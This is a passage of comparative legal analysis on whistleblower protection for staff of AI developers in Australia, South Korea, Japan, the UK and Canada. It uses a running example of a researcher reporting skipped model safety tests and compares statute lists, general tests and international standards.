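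ASIC could have passed the report to the agencies that needed it, and the Act lets it share a whistleblower's identity with them. But its staff might not have recognised that the report was urgent. Services Australia's security team took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September.

An engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team works, would have had much less certain protection. The parent company may be a regulated entity, but getting an Australian remedy for a dismissal in California could be very difficult.

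The government is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If the duty included a deadline, employees could identify a missed deadline as a clear breach. They would still need to report it to ASIC or APRA, unless ministers also added an AI or cyber security body to the list of those that can receive protected disclosures.

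### Public officials

The PID Act lets current and former federal officials report wrongdoing by agencies, other officials and government contractors. It expressly covers illegal conduct, maladministration and conduct that unreasonably increases a risk to someone's health or safety. Officials normally report to a supervisor or a designated officer in their agency. They can go to outsiders if the resulting investigation is inadequate or too slow, or if there is a substantial and imminent danger, but much tighter limits apply to intelligence information.

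A Services Australia analyst who thought managers had mishandled OpenAI's email could use the PID Act, but disagreeing with their decision to rate the incident "low" impact would not be enough on its own. A tester at the AI Safety Institute could report that a department was using an unsafe model on patients. The tester could report a private developer under the Act for skipping its own tests only if the developer was a government contractor and the failure was connected with its contract.

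The government has been reforming the PID Act in two stages. Parliament passed the first in 2023. For the second, *Public sector whistleblower reforms* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) set out a draft bill that would simplify the Act, strengthen its protections and create a Whistleblower Ombudsman within the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The department received 16 submissions and said in November 2025 that they had informed its further work on the bill. In mid-2026, Mallesons still described the Whistleblower Ombudsman as a proposal.

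### How whistleblowers have fared

The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal charity, has studied the decided cases to see how often these laws help whistleblowers. *The hard truth about whistleblowing in Australia* (Carney, 2026) cites 2025 evidence to a Senate committee that about 80 whistleblower matters had reached judgment under federal law and that one whistleblower had won compensation, of A$5,000.

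Carney's article is an opinion piece by a critic of the system, and the figures leave out settlements, which probably include many of the strongest claims. Even so, one award in about 80 matters is a very poor result for laws that appear generous. UK whistleblowers have done much better at full hearings, though the two counts may cover different kinds of ruling.

Regulators can also enforce the law themselves. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered TerraCom, a coal company, to pay A$7.5 million in ASIC's first case over harm to a whistleblower. The penalty goes to the government, not the whistleblower, but it is large enough for other companies to notice.

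Disclosures to ASIC rose from an average of 207 between 2015 and 2019 to 736 after the reforms, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblower Laws*.

The two best-known prosecutions involved public officials. Richard Boyle, a debt collection officer at the Australian Taxation Office, tried to expose what he believed were unlawful practices, and prosecutors originally laid 66 charges against him. Several concerned how he gathered evidence, for example by photographing taxpayers' information. In 2024 the South Australian Court of Appeal held that the PID Act protects making a disclosure, but not acts done to prepare for it. Boyle then pleaded guilty to four charges, and in August 2025 a judge released him on a good behaviour bond without recording a conviction.

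The Corporations Act has similar wording, so the ruling matters to AI staff. A researcher may be immune for sending test logs to ASIC but not for copying them from a restricted server. It is safer to tell ASIC where the logs are, unless the company is likely to delete them.

David McBride, a military lawyer, gave journalists classified documents about Australian forces in Afghanistan. He had planned to rely on the PID Act but dropped that defence in 2022, after the government sought to keep expert evidence out of court on national security grounds. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison. His case is more relevant to AI workers on classified defence contracts than to those who test public chatbots.

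### Whether to create a Whistleblower Protection Authority

Australia's record suggests that whistleblowers need help using their rights more than they need new ones. An employee who follows the Corporations Act has to identify the right kind of manager or regulator, wait 90 days and write a formal notice, often while the company is preparing to dismiss them. Reformers therefore want a Whistleblower Protection Authority. In 2017 a parliamentary committee proposed letting it investigate reprisals and take cases to court on whistleblowers' behalf. Members of parliament introduced a bill to create the authority in February 2025, but it did not proceed after that year's election.

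A Senate committee examined the idea later in 2025. Carney writes in *Silencing the evidence* that the committee called the PID Act "unfit for purpose" but avoided prescribing a solution. He also criticises the committee for keeping 16 of 31 submissions confidential. In one submission, Peter Tregear, a former head of the Canberra School of Music, objected that the bill gave the proposed authority broad immunity and too little independent oversight.

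The government's response is the Whistleblower Ombudsman, which would be cheaper and quicker to set up because the Commonwealth Ombudsman already exists. Carney doubts that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would use its powers. He points to Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, and says the Ombudsman did not compel evidence even when it knew departments had supplied misleading information. The new office would serve the public sector, so it would do little for an employee of a private AI company.

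For companies, the government has left the question to a Treasury review, which took submissions from 2 June to 29 July and must produce a report for ministers to put before Parliament (Australian Treasury, 2026). The Treasury asked about an authority, rewards for whistleblowers, protection for gathering documents, and adding regulators to the list, but did not commit to any of them. It was cautious about rewards, which it thought could attract speculative reports.

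The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, asked the government to consider a "no wrong door" approach for wrongdoing that concerns several regulators (Brownlee 2026, *Complexity of frameworks creating challenges for whistleblowers, says Law Council*). An accounting body called for a single whistleblowing authority and greater incentives (Tse 2026, *Whistleblower protections need 'rethink' with greater incentives, support*).

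A "no wrong door" rule would be the most useful of these changes for AI staff if it covered every federal agency. The engineer in August could then have written straight to Services Australia. Mallesons warns that adding regulators could widen what people may report beyond what the law intended. But ministers could add the AI Safety Institute under the existing Act without waiting for the review or changing the definition of reportable conduct.

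## South Korea and Japan: protection tied to lists of statutes

South Korea's and Japan's whistleblower Acts each protect people who report breaches of about 500 listed statutes. Neither Act covers a worker who reports a danger that breaches none of them. Under both Acts, the breach must also carry some kind of sanction, so adding an AI statute to the list may not be enough to protect AI staff.

### Who may report in South Korea, and what

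South Korea's Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act took effect in September 2011. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which administers the Act, has published an article-by-article commentary on it, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). An older law already protected people who reported public-sector corruption, but many other whistleblowers had no protection. The commentary gives the example of a civilian employee of the US forces in Seoul who revealed that the army had poured formaldehyde into the Han River. The army's commander apologised, but the army refused to renew the employee's contract.

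Anyone may report under the Act, including foreigners living in South Korea. An outside tester, a rejected job applicant or a hobbyist who tries to break chatbots can qualify, though UK law would exclude most of them. The Act also protects people who testify or provide evidence once an investigation has begun. It does not protect someone who only helps the whistleblower prepare the report, so a colleague who copies test logs for the researcher takes a risk.

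The Act defines retaliation broadly too. Besides dismissal and demotion, it covers blacklisting, cancelling a contract, withdrawing access to secret information and restricting someone's budget or staff. If an AI company cut a safety team's computing power because one of its members had made a report, that could count as retaliation.

The Act is much narrower about what people may report. The conduct must harm health, safety, the environment, consumers, fair competition or a comparable public interest. It must also breach a statute listed in the Act's annex, and the breach must carry a criminal penalty or an administrative sanction, such as a fine, a suspended licence or an order to put something right.

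The commentary illustrates the last requirement with workplace bullying. The Labour Standards Act is in the annex and bans bullying by employers and colleagues, but it sets a fine only for employers. Someone who reports a bullying colleague has therefore not made a public interest report, even though the colleague broke a listed statute.

In June 2019, the Seoul Administrative Court held that a report can qualify if an ordinary person, knowing what was known at the time, could reasonably infer that a violation might exist, so the whistleblower does not have to be right. "Might" is a lower threshold than the UK's "likely". But the possible violation must still be a listed breach, so the ruling doesn't help a researcher who is certain that a model is dangerous but also that the company has broken no law.

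### The growing annex

The annex has almost tripled in length since 2011.

| Date | Statutes in the annex |
| --- | --- |
| September 2011 | 180 |
| January 2016 | 279 |
| May 2018 | 284 |
| November 2020 | 467 |
| April 2021 | 471 |
| August 2026 | 497 |

The largest expansion, in 2020, added 182 statutes. Moon reports in *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled* that they included laws on sexual violence, child abuse and military service. The headline refers to the "Nth Room" case, in which men ran chat rooms that sold videos of sexual abuse. Before the change, people could report such crimes to the police, but this did not make them public interest whistleblowers.

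The annex still omits some serious crimes. At a press conference in August 2026, campaign groups including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy complained that it left out embezzlement, breach of trust and abuse of authority. OhmyNews's *공익신고자보호법안, 포괄주의 도입해야* describes a bill the groups support, introduced by legislator Shin Jang-sik, which would replace the list with a test of whether the conduct harms the public interest. The National Assembly put the bill on a fast track in September 2025. By the time of the press conference, the 330 days allowed for that procedure had passed, but the bill was still waiting for a final vote.

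### Whether people can report breaches of the AI Basic Act

South Korea's general statute on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns "high-impact" AI, which Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights, in areas such as energy, health care and policing. Companies operating these systems may have duties on risk management, transparency, reliability and user protection, according to APAA (2026), an association of patent attorneys. The Act also requires developers of models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce the risks.

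New statutes are not added to the annex automatically, and the published counts do not show whether the AI Basic Act is among the 497. The whistleblower Act covers people who report a breach of the AI Basic Act only if the annex lists that statute. They can check the current annex or ask the Commission before reporting.

If the annex does list the AI Basic Act, protection still depends on which of that Act's duties carry a sanction. As enacted, it sets fines of up to 30 million won (very roughly £15,000) for not telling users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, not appointing a representative in South Korea when a foreign company needs one, and disobeying a government order. It sets no direct fine for failing to assess a model's risks, but the science ministry can order a company to correct that failure, and corrective orders count as sanctions under the whistleblower Act. An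 employee should therefore be able to report a missing risk assessment as well as a failure to tell users about AI.

The Act's one-year grace period makes this slightly less certain, because a company could argue that nobody could yet sanction it for the breach. The better answer is that protection under the whistleblower Act depends on whether the law allows a sanction, not whether officials currently intend to impose one. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

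The Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of headings for the AI Basic Act also includes an article on an AI Safety Institute. The UK's AISI has no statutory basis. But the whistleblower Act covers reports to bodies with power to supervise or investigate the reported conduct, so a researcher would be safer writing to the ministry or the Commission than to the institute.

### Reporting through a lawyer

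Whistleblowers can report to the company itself, the authority that supervises it, the police or prosecutors, the Commission, or a member of the National Assembly. The Act does not protect reports to journalists.

Whistleblowers must also give their names, because the Act does not treat anonymous reports as public interest reports. Since October 2018, they have been able to avoid this by asking a lawyer to report to the Commission for them. The Commission seals the whistleblower's details and opens them only if the whistleblower consents, for example when applying for protection.

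This comes fairly close to the anonymous channel that the *Right to Warn* letter asked for. An AI researcher would have to trust one lawyer with their name, but the officials who handle the report would not know it. The seal is less useful if the report's contents identify the researcher, so the lawyer should leave out details that could do so.

### What the Commission can do after retaliation

A British whistleblower has to sue, but a South Korean one can apply to the Commission, which can order the employer to reverse the retaliation. Since 2018, applicants have had a year to do this, up from three months. If the employer ignores the order, the Commission can charge it up to 30 million won at a time, twice a year, until it complies. A manager who dismisses someone for reporting can go to prison for up to three years, and one who reveals a whistleblower's identity for up to five. Whistleblowers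 can also sue for up to three times their losses.

The law presumes that any harmful treatment within two years of a report is retaliation. The Seoul High Court has made this presumption very hard to rebut. According to the Commission's commentary, the employer must show a clear reason for acting that would have existed without any of the events surrounding the report. Proving that it would have done the same thing without the report itself is not enough. The court reasoned that conflict between a whistleblower and the people they accuse is almost unavoidable and often begins before the report.

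This test would probably have helped Ling Kong, the London bank auditor who lost her whistleblowing claim because her employer objected to how she had criticised a colleague. Under South Korean law, the employer would have struggled to separate that dispute from the concern that led to it.

In another case from June 2019, the head of a care organisation's centre told the district office that someone had abused an elderly person, and later lost the post. The opposing side pointed to a dispute between the two. The Seoul Administrative Court held that personal conflict did not make the report improper, because an improper purpose had to be comparable to demanding money or special treatment. It also treated the end of the appointment as retaliation, although the head was not an employee. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it dropped a freelance tester after she made a report and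 argued that she disliked the head of evaluations.

Protection against retaliation through the courts is weak, since the commentary says that a criminal complaint against a whistleblower does not normally count as retaliation. Segye Ilbo's *與 전현희 “공익신고자, 국가가 공식 인정해야”* reports that the legislator Jeon Hyun-heui, a former head of the Commission, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would treat lawsuits and complaints meant to punish whistleblowers as retaliation. Under her bill, the Commission would also certify people as public interest whistleblowers, a status they currently have to prove themselves when taken to court. Courts would have to reduce or waive whistleblowers' punishment for crimes connected with their reports, which is now optional.

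### Rewards

Insiders can claim a share of the money the state recovers because of their report. For this purpose, insiders include contractors, trainees and staff of a parent company or subsidiary, so an employee of an American developer could claim a reward for reporting its South Korean subsidiary. Outsiders can receive only a separate, discretionary award.

The whistleblower's share of the money recovered used to fall from 30 per cent to 4 per cent as the sum rose. For claims made since 29 September 2026, it is 30 per cent whatever the sum, according to SBS's *부패 공익신고 보상금 '수입 회복액 30%'로*. The Commission can still pay less if the whistleblower contributed little or got details wrong. Rewards for public interest reports already had no upper limit.

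The reward under the scheme depends on the size of the fine. If a regulator fined an AI company 10 billion won for misusing personal data, the researcher who reported it could receive 3 billion won. A report that led to the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act would bring at most 9 million won, probably less than a month or two of the researcher's salary. Rewards will therefore give AI staff little reason to report safety failures unless the same conduct also breaks a law with higher penalties.

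### How often South Korean whistleblowers get protection

Despite these strong rules, the Commission rarely orders protection. Park (2026), in *부패·공익신고 늘지만 보호 신청 인용은 6% 남짓*, writes that the Commission received 16,253 reports of corruption and public interest violations between the start of 2024 and August 2026, and granted only about 6 per cent of applications for protection.

Yang's *복기왕, 공익신고자보호법 개정안 대표발의* gives even starker figures for public interest reports alone. Public bodies handled 5.31 million in 2023 and 8.21 million in 2024, yet whistleblowers made only about 80 to 100 applications for protection each year, and the Commission granted one each year. Most of the reports probably came from members of the public about matters such as traffic offences, where there was no employer who could retaliate. The number of applications is a better guide to how many people suffered serious retaliation,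 though it misses anyone who didn't know they could apply.

*부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건* (Kim, 2026) reports that the number of protection cases rose from 169 in 2021 to 639 in 2025. That is far more than Yang's count of applications, so the two probably use different definitions. In 2025, 106 cases ran past the legal limit of 90 days. The slowest took 942 days, long enough that an AI researcher awaiting reinstatement would return to models several generations newer than the one they had reported.

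A success rate of 6 per cent, let alone 1 per cent, is hard to reconcile with a presumption that employers can hardly ever rebut. Most likely, many applicants fail before the presumption applies, because the Commission does not accept that they made a qualifying report or suffered retaliation. These figures do not show how many applicants deserved to win, however. Some will have settled, and others may have reported something outside the annex.

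### The skipped tests in Seoul

Suppose the researcher in the evaluation example works in Seoul.

In variant A, where the company broke a legal duty, a report qualifies for protection if the duty came from a listed statute and the breach carries a sanction. Breaking a contract with a customer does not count, though it could be enough in the UK.

In variant B, the company broke only its own safety policy, which is not in the annex. The researcher would need to find a listed statute on misleading claims to consumers, and evidence that the company had told consumers it ran the tests.

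In variant C, the company broke no rule, so the whistleblower Act does not apply, even if the model could kill many people. But a frontier developer in South Korea may find it difficult to skip its tests without breaking a rule. If the company trained the model with enough computing power for the AI Basic Act's safety duties to apply, and did nothing else to assess its risks, it would have broken that Act, as in variant A. The researcher would then be protected if the whistleblower Act's annex lists the AI Basic Act.

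Consumer law offers another possible route. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a business that fails to tell the government about a serious defect it has discovered in something it sold, where the defect could harm consumers' lives, health or property. This failure breaches a listed statute and carries a fine. The example would fit the case of an engineer whose company knows that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It fits the evaluation example less well, because a company that never ran the tests does not know of any defect, and most victims of an attack would not be its customers.

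Ordinary employment law still protects a researcher whose report falls outside the Act, because most South Korean employers need a just reason to dismiss someone. But the researcher would not get the Act's presumption, sealed identity or reward.

### What workers may report in Japan

Japan's 2004 Whistleblower Protection Act, like the UK's law, makes disclosures to outsiders harder to protect, but it uses a list of laws instead of the UK's broad categories of wrongdoing. The Cabinet Office's *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026) describes the list as about 500 laws that protect people's lives, bodies, property and other interests. The Act covers only reports of conduct for which one of these laws provides a criminal penalty or an administrative fine.

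Japan's list includes the Penal Code, so workers there can report embezzlement, while the South Korean campaigners complain that workers in South Korea cannot. But Japan lets fewer people report than South Korea does. The Act covers workers, agency staff, company officers, recent leavers and, since December 2026, freelancers. They can report their own employer or a business for which they do work, so an employee of a testing firm can report the AI developer that hired the firm, but a hobbyist with no work connection to the developer cannot.

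Japan's *公益通報者保護法* (Japanese Law Translation, 2004) requires that the breach has happened or is "about to" happen. That should cover an unlawful launch planned for tomorrow, but probably not a researcher who expects the company to start breaking the law next year if it keeps cutting the safety budget.

### Why the AI Promotion Act gives workers nothing to report

Japan passed its own AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance. It has no penalties for companies that ignore the guidance.

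Suppose officials advise a developer to test its models for biological weapons risks, and the developer tells its staff to ignore the advice. The whistleblower Act does not protect an employee who reports this, because ignoring the advice carries no criminal penalty or fine.

Some laws on the list punish a breach only if the company then disobeys a regulator's order to comply. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers these breaches too, and a worker can report one before any order is made. The AI Promotion Act does not allow such orders, so a worker can't get protection for reporting a breach of it on this basis either.

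Adding the AI Promotion Act to Japan's list of statutes would have no effect until parliament also gave the Act penalties or enforceable orders. South Korea's legislators could extend protection by listing the AI Basic Act, if they have not already done so, because that Act already has sanctions.

There are reasonable arguments for a law without penalties. Developers may share more with officials who can't fine them, and legislators may not yet know what to require. But these arguments are about how to regulate companies, and neither justifies leaving employees at risk of dismissal for telling the government that its guidance is not working.

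### Telling the employer, an authority or the press

| Recipient | What the worker must believe | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer, or someone it has designated | That there is a reportable breach | None |
| An authority with power to act on the breach | The same, on reasonable grounds such as having seen it or having evidence | None |
| The same authority, in a signed written report | That there is a reportable breach | None |
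| A journalist, or another outsider who can help prevent the harm | The same, on reasonable grounds | A specific reason for going outside |

The signed-report option helps people with incomplete evidence. For example, a researcher who finds an empty test folder can report their suspicion to the right authority if they sign the report. The same report would be riskier under the UK's "substantially true" test.

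A worker can go to the press if, for example, they have grounds to expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence. They can also do so if they have reported internally in writing and the employer has not said within 20 days that it will investigate. Australian company staff must tell a regulator and then wait at least 90 days before going to the press.

In Japan, imminent danger to someone's life or body is another acceptable reason for going to the press, but the worker must still be reporting a breach that carries a penalty. A researcher with convincing evidence that an untested model was about to cause deaths could still have no protection, because no listed law required the tests. In the UK, danger alone can make a disclosure qualify.

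Japan's AI Safety Institute can't order a company to do anything, so it would not normally count as an authority with power to act. As in the UK, a developer could protect its own staff when they report to the institute by designating it to receive internal reports.

### The 2025 amendment

Japan's parliament passed a major amendment on 4 June 2025, after a government committee recommended changes in December 2024 (Baker McKenzie's *Japan*). The government set 1 December 2026 as the starting date (the Consumer Affairs Agency's notice to industry associations, *公益通報者保護法の改正について（協力依頼）*, 2025). A newspaper article carried by Head Topics, *公益通報者保護法改正施行、フリーランス保護拡大も報復手段の穴は残る*, reported early that month that the amendment had taken effect.

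The Act already banned retaliation, but workers had to enforce the ban by suing. Dismissing or disciplining a worker for a public interest report is now also a crime. The person responsible can be imprisoned for up to six months or fined up to 300,000 yen, and the company can be fined up to 30 million yen, roughly £150,000. That is a small sum for a frontier AI developer, so the threat of prison will probably deter its managers more than the fine on the company.

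If an employer in Japan dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of the worker's report, a civil court must now presume that the report was the reason. A company that says it dismissed a researcher in a reorganisation would therefore have to prove it. The presumption does not cover transfers, so a worker moved to a pointless job still has to prove that the report was the reason. South Korea's presumption lasts two years and covers every kind of retaliation.

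The Act now protects freelancers while they work for a client and for a year afterwards. A self-employed tester who works for several AI developers would qualify, though she probably has no claim in the UK. A developer that ends her contract because she made a report breaks the Act. However, the Cabinet Office describes the new crime as covering only the dismissal or discipline of workers, so she would have to sue.

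Employers also may not obstruct reports, for instance by making staff promise not to report. DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations* notes that such agreements are void. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not stop a developer's Tokyo staff from reporting a crime to the authorities, but it might still stop them from describing a danger that involves no breach of the law.

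The amendment bans trying to identify a whistleblower without a legitimate reason, a rule found in article 11-3 according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026). A manager who asks the IT department for the name of everyone who opened the test folder, just to find out who complained, would break this rule. The company might say it was investigating a leak of trade secrets, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real purpose. The new criminal penalties do not cover such searches.

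Employers with more than 300 staff must also tell them how to make a report. The Consumer Affairs Agency's impact assessment, *規制の事前評価書* (2025), argues that internal reporting works only if employees know about it and trust it. Many AI start-ups are too small for this duty to apply.

The law still does not excuse workers who take internal documents to support a report. A researcher disciplined for copying test logs would therefore have to argue that the company was really punishing the report.

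### Olympus and Hyogo

The best-known Japanese case involves Masaharu Hamada, a salesman at the camera and medical equipment company Olympus. In 2007 he told the company's compliance office that his superiors were trying to hire staff away from a business partner. The office revealed his name to his superiors, and the company moved him to a job unrelated to his experience. He lost at first, but in 2011 the Tokyo High Court held that Olympus had abused its powers as an employer by transferring him and ordered it to pay him 2.2 million yen.

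Hamada won mainly under general employment law, which can also protect AI staff whose concerns fall outside the list of statutes. Japanese courts can strike down a transfer or dismissal that has no legitimate purpose, whether or not the whistleblower Act applies. But Hamada spent years in court and won only a modest sum. The 2025 amendment would not have helped him much, because neither the new crime nor the presumption covers transfers.

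A more recent dispute shows why the ban on searching for whistleblowers was needed. In 2024 an official in Hyogo prefecture accused the governor, Motohiko Saito, of bullying staff. Saito identified the official, decided that the accusations were defamatory and outside the whistleblower Act, and suspended him for three months. An independent committee later found that the search had broken the Act. A list of statutes makes it easier for employers to judge complaints about themselves in this way, because an employer that finds no listed offence in the accusations can conclude that it is free to search for the whistleblower.

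Japan has no enforcement figures comparable to South Korea's, partly because no Japanese agency can order an employer to reinstate a whistleblower. Prosecutors also could not bring charges over a retaliatory dismissal before December 2026, so it will take some time to see whether they use the new criminal provision.

### The skipped tests in Tokyo

If the researcher works in Tokyo, the legal duty in variant A cannot come from the AI Promotion Act. To be protected, the researcher must report a breach of another law that carries a penalty, such as a privacy offence if the company needed the tests to protect personal data. As in South Korea, a broken contract with a customer is not enough.

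Variant B is more promising if the developer advertised its safety policy. Japanese law on misleading advertising allows the Consumer Affairs Agency to order a company to stop making false claims about its products, and a company that disobeys commits an offence. If the developer told consumers that it had run the tests, the researcher could report that claim to the agency. If it had only published the policy and then ignored it, the researcher would probably have nothing to report.

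The whistleblower Act does not cover variant C, so the researcher's best protection would be the general rule that a dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds. Raising the danger internally first would be safer, since a court would be unlikely to accept that as a reasonable ground for dismissal. Sending confidential test records to a newspaper would give the company a much stronger ground. A freelance tester in the same position could rely on neither the whistleblower Act nor the rule on dismissals.

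## Lists, general tests and international standards compared

A researcher in Tokyo who reports the skipped tests in variant C is not protected by Japan's whistleblower Act, because no law on the Act's list required the tests. The same report would very probably qualify for protection in Sydney, because Australian law has a different definition of what people may report.

### The skipped tests in five countries

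The table covers a researcher at a private developer who reports to a recipient the law allows. It assumes the company made no false claims about the tests. "Protected" means that the whistleblower law covers the report, not that the researcher would win a claim.

| Country | A: broke a legal duty | B: broke only its own safety policy | C: broke no rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Protected: any legal obligation counts, even a contract | Unclear: needs a legal duty or a danger as well | Unclear: danger counts, but the law sets no minimum probability |
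| Canada | Unclear: the breach must normally be an offence | Unprotected: no offence | Unprotected: danger alone is not enough |
| Australia | Protected: misconduct includes breach of duty | Protected, on the regulator's reading of "improper state of affairs" | Protected, though untested: "danger to the public" |
| South Korea | Unclear: needs a listed statute and a sanction | Unprotected: a policy is not a listed statute | Unprotected: danger alone is not enough |
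| Japan | Unclear: needs a listed law and a penalty | Unprotected: a policy is not a listed law | Unprotected: danger alone is not enough |

Australia does best here, but its courts have almost never awarded whistleblowers compensation. South Korea protects nobody in variants B and C, but people who qualify in other cases get a presumption of retaliation that employers can hardly rebut. None of the five countries combines Australia's definition with South Korea's remedies.

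Foreign law can improve the UK's results. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and makes its commitments legally binding. A company that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. UK whistleblower law also covers breaches of foreign law, so if the developer promised the biological weapons tests in its framework, variant B becomes variant A for its London staff. The EU's AI Act could have the same effect, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them.

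British workers may therefore benefit from foreign AI rules. By contrast, section 425.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers only offences under Canadian law, and the South Korean and Japanese lists contain only those countries' own statutes.

### What lists do well and badly

Workers covered by a list can check whether a statute is on it before they report anything. Most listed statutes also have an agency that enforces them, so the worker can find an official with the power to act. The UK's general categories don't guarantee that there is such an official. A British researcher may have a qualifying concern about a dangerous model but no more suitable body to report it to than the local council.

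A list gives less certainty than it seems to, though, because a South Korean worker has to check 497 statutes and then find out whether the particular duty carries a sanction. A lawyer could probably answer that in an afternoon, but a London researcher could not find out, however long they looked, whether a 2 per cent chance of mass deaths is enough for protection.

Lists also lag behind events. To cover AI, legislators may have to pass a statute with sanctions and then add it to the list. Japan has not yet passed such a statute, as its AI law has no penalties.

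### General tests and guesswork

A general test can cover a new technology without new legislation. Parliament wrote the UK's health and safety category after ferry and oil platform disasters, and a tribunal could apply the same words to an AI model. But a worker may not learn whether the test applies until a hearing, long after losing their job.

UK evidence is mixed on how much this uncertainty matters. According to BDBF, the 2025 government review found that people often see terms such as "reasonable belief", "public interest" and "worker" as vague or subjective. Stephenson Harwood reports that some stakeholders make the same complaint about the public interest test, while others value its flexibility and say it doesn't seem to discourage whistleblowers. The National Law Review reports that, according to the government's consultation, parties rarely dispute that test.

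The lack of disputes about the public interest offers AI staff little reassurance. They can usually show that mass deaths would concern the public, but have difficulty showing that anyone is "likely" to be "endangered". Tribunal disputes also leave out people who read the law, could not tell whether it covered them, and kept quiet.

### Adding danger to the public

A hybrid law has a general test or a list, and also expressly protects reports of danger to the public. Australia comes closest among the five countries. SB 53, another example, protects reports that a company has broken its rules and reports of specific and substantial dangers to public health, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

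South Korea or Japan could add a provision protecting reports of danger to the public and keep its list for everything else. Workers reporting an ordinary breach could still check the list, and only those reporting a lawful danger would have to rely on the broader wording. The new provision would need to say who receives these reports, because no agency enforces the law on a danger that no statute covers. South Korea could use its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which already receives reports of every kind, but Japan would have to choose or create a body.

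The provision's usefulness would depend on its wording. Some American states protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, and Canada has a similar provision for its federal public servants. A report from an AI researcher who can name the model and the kind of weapon, but not the attacker, the victims or the date, might not count as "specific". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A 2 per cent chance of thousands of deaths fits that description fairly well. The financial threshold would also help someone worried about an attack on a payments system that would cause no physical harm.

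Even a broad reference to public health might miss some concerns. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that it would clearly cover risks from AI persuasion. Legislators could mention national security and public safety as well as health, as the UK is considering.

Some overlap with the existing UK categories need not rule out new ones. The Department for Business and Trade's *Whistleblowing protections against sexual harassment* (2024) acknowledged a similar overlap before Parliament added sexual harassment as a category.

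### Whether this would protect mere disagreement

Employers can object that a danger-based test would turn arguments about risk into legal disputes. A frontier developer may employ dozens of people who think the industry is moving too fast. If each of them could make a protected disclosure whenever they lost an argument about a launch, managers might become afraid to discipline anyone on the safety team for any reason.

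Usually, the worker's belief must be reasonable. This excludes someone who has no evidence, but it doesn't exclude reasonable disagreement, which is common in AI. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 3 out of 100 dangerous laboratory questions. One researcher thinks the model is safe to release and another doesn't, both for sensible reasons. If the second researcher reports the result to a regulator as a danger to the public, a tribunal would probably find the belief reasonable.

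The requirement to disclose information is a better filter. The second researcher can report the 3 answers and what they contained. A colleague who writes only that "we are racing towards disaster" would fail the requirement in the UK because that is an opinion. The requirement can therefore separate people who have facts about a particular model from people who dislike the company's strategy, although some people will belong to both groups.

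Protecting the second researcher also burdens the company less than the objection implies. The company can still release the model and discipline the researcher for refusing to work on it, but it can't punish the researcher for making the report. If the researcher turns out to be wrong, the company has lost some time answering questions. If it could dismiss researchers for such reports, others might keep a worse result to themselves.

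Limiting who may receive the report keeps most disagreements out of the newspapers, but regulators then have to sort serious warnings from weak ones, the burden Howard Kennedy warned of in *Whistleblowing*. AISI's scientists could judge the 3 answers quickly, but a council's inspectors could not. The objection is a good reason to require facts and provide an expert recipient, but a weak one for leaving dangers out of the law.

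### What international instruments ask for

Most international instruments on whistleblowing deal with corruption, and the ones that cover danger to the public do not bind anyone.

All five countries are parties to the UN Convention against Corruption, a binding treaty. But Article 33 of the convention requires governments only to consider protecting people who report its offences, such as bribery and embezzlement, to the authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Article 33 would be relevant if the developer bribed an official to ignore the missing tests, but not if the tests were missing and no corruption was involved.

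The Council of Europe's Recommendation (2014)7 is much more relevant to AI. It recommends that member states protect people who report threats or harm to the public interest that they learned about through work. The minimum scope includes risks to public health and safety as well as violations of law, so a country that followed it fully would protect reports of serious dangers even when no rule had been broken. Of the five countries, only the UK is a member of the Council of Europe, and its health and safety category comes close to meeting the recommendation. Because the recommendation is not binding, a British researcher could use it to argue for reform but could not bring a claim under it.

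All five countries belong to the G20, whose leaders endorsed principles on whistleblower protection in 2019. These are political commitments that no court enforces. Under the principles, governments should define protected disclosures broadly but clearly, which is hard in practice, as the differences between lists and general tests show. The principles came out of the G20's anti-corruption work, so a government can follow them without protecting reports about dangerous technology.

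The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has standards for both governments and companies. In its 2021 recommendation on foreign bribery, it asks governments to protect people who report that crime and related offences. The recommendation isn't binding, but other governments review each country's record on bribery and publish their findings. These reviews put some pressure on countries with weak whistleblower laws, though not over AI safety.

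The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies come closer to the evaluation example. The 2011 edition recommended that companies not discipline workers who reported, in good faith, practices that broke the law, the guidelines or the company's own policies. Variant B falls into the last category. A worker can complain to a national contact point, a government office that handles disputes under the guidelines, but the office can't order the company to pay compensation or reinstate the worker.

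ISO 37002, published in 2021 by the International Organization for Standardization, is guidance for organisations on how to receive, assess and deal with whistleblowers' reports. Its definition of wrongdoing includes breaches of an organisation's own policies and risks to public health and safety. A developer that adopted it fully would accept the researcher's report in all three variants. But adoption is voluntary, and the standard gives a dismissed researcher no right to sue.

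### A best-practice guide for AI

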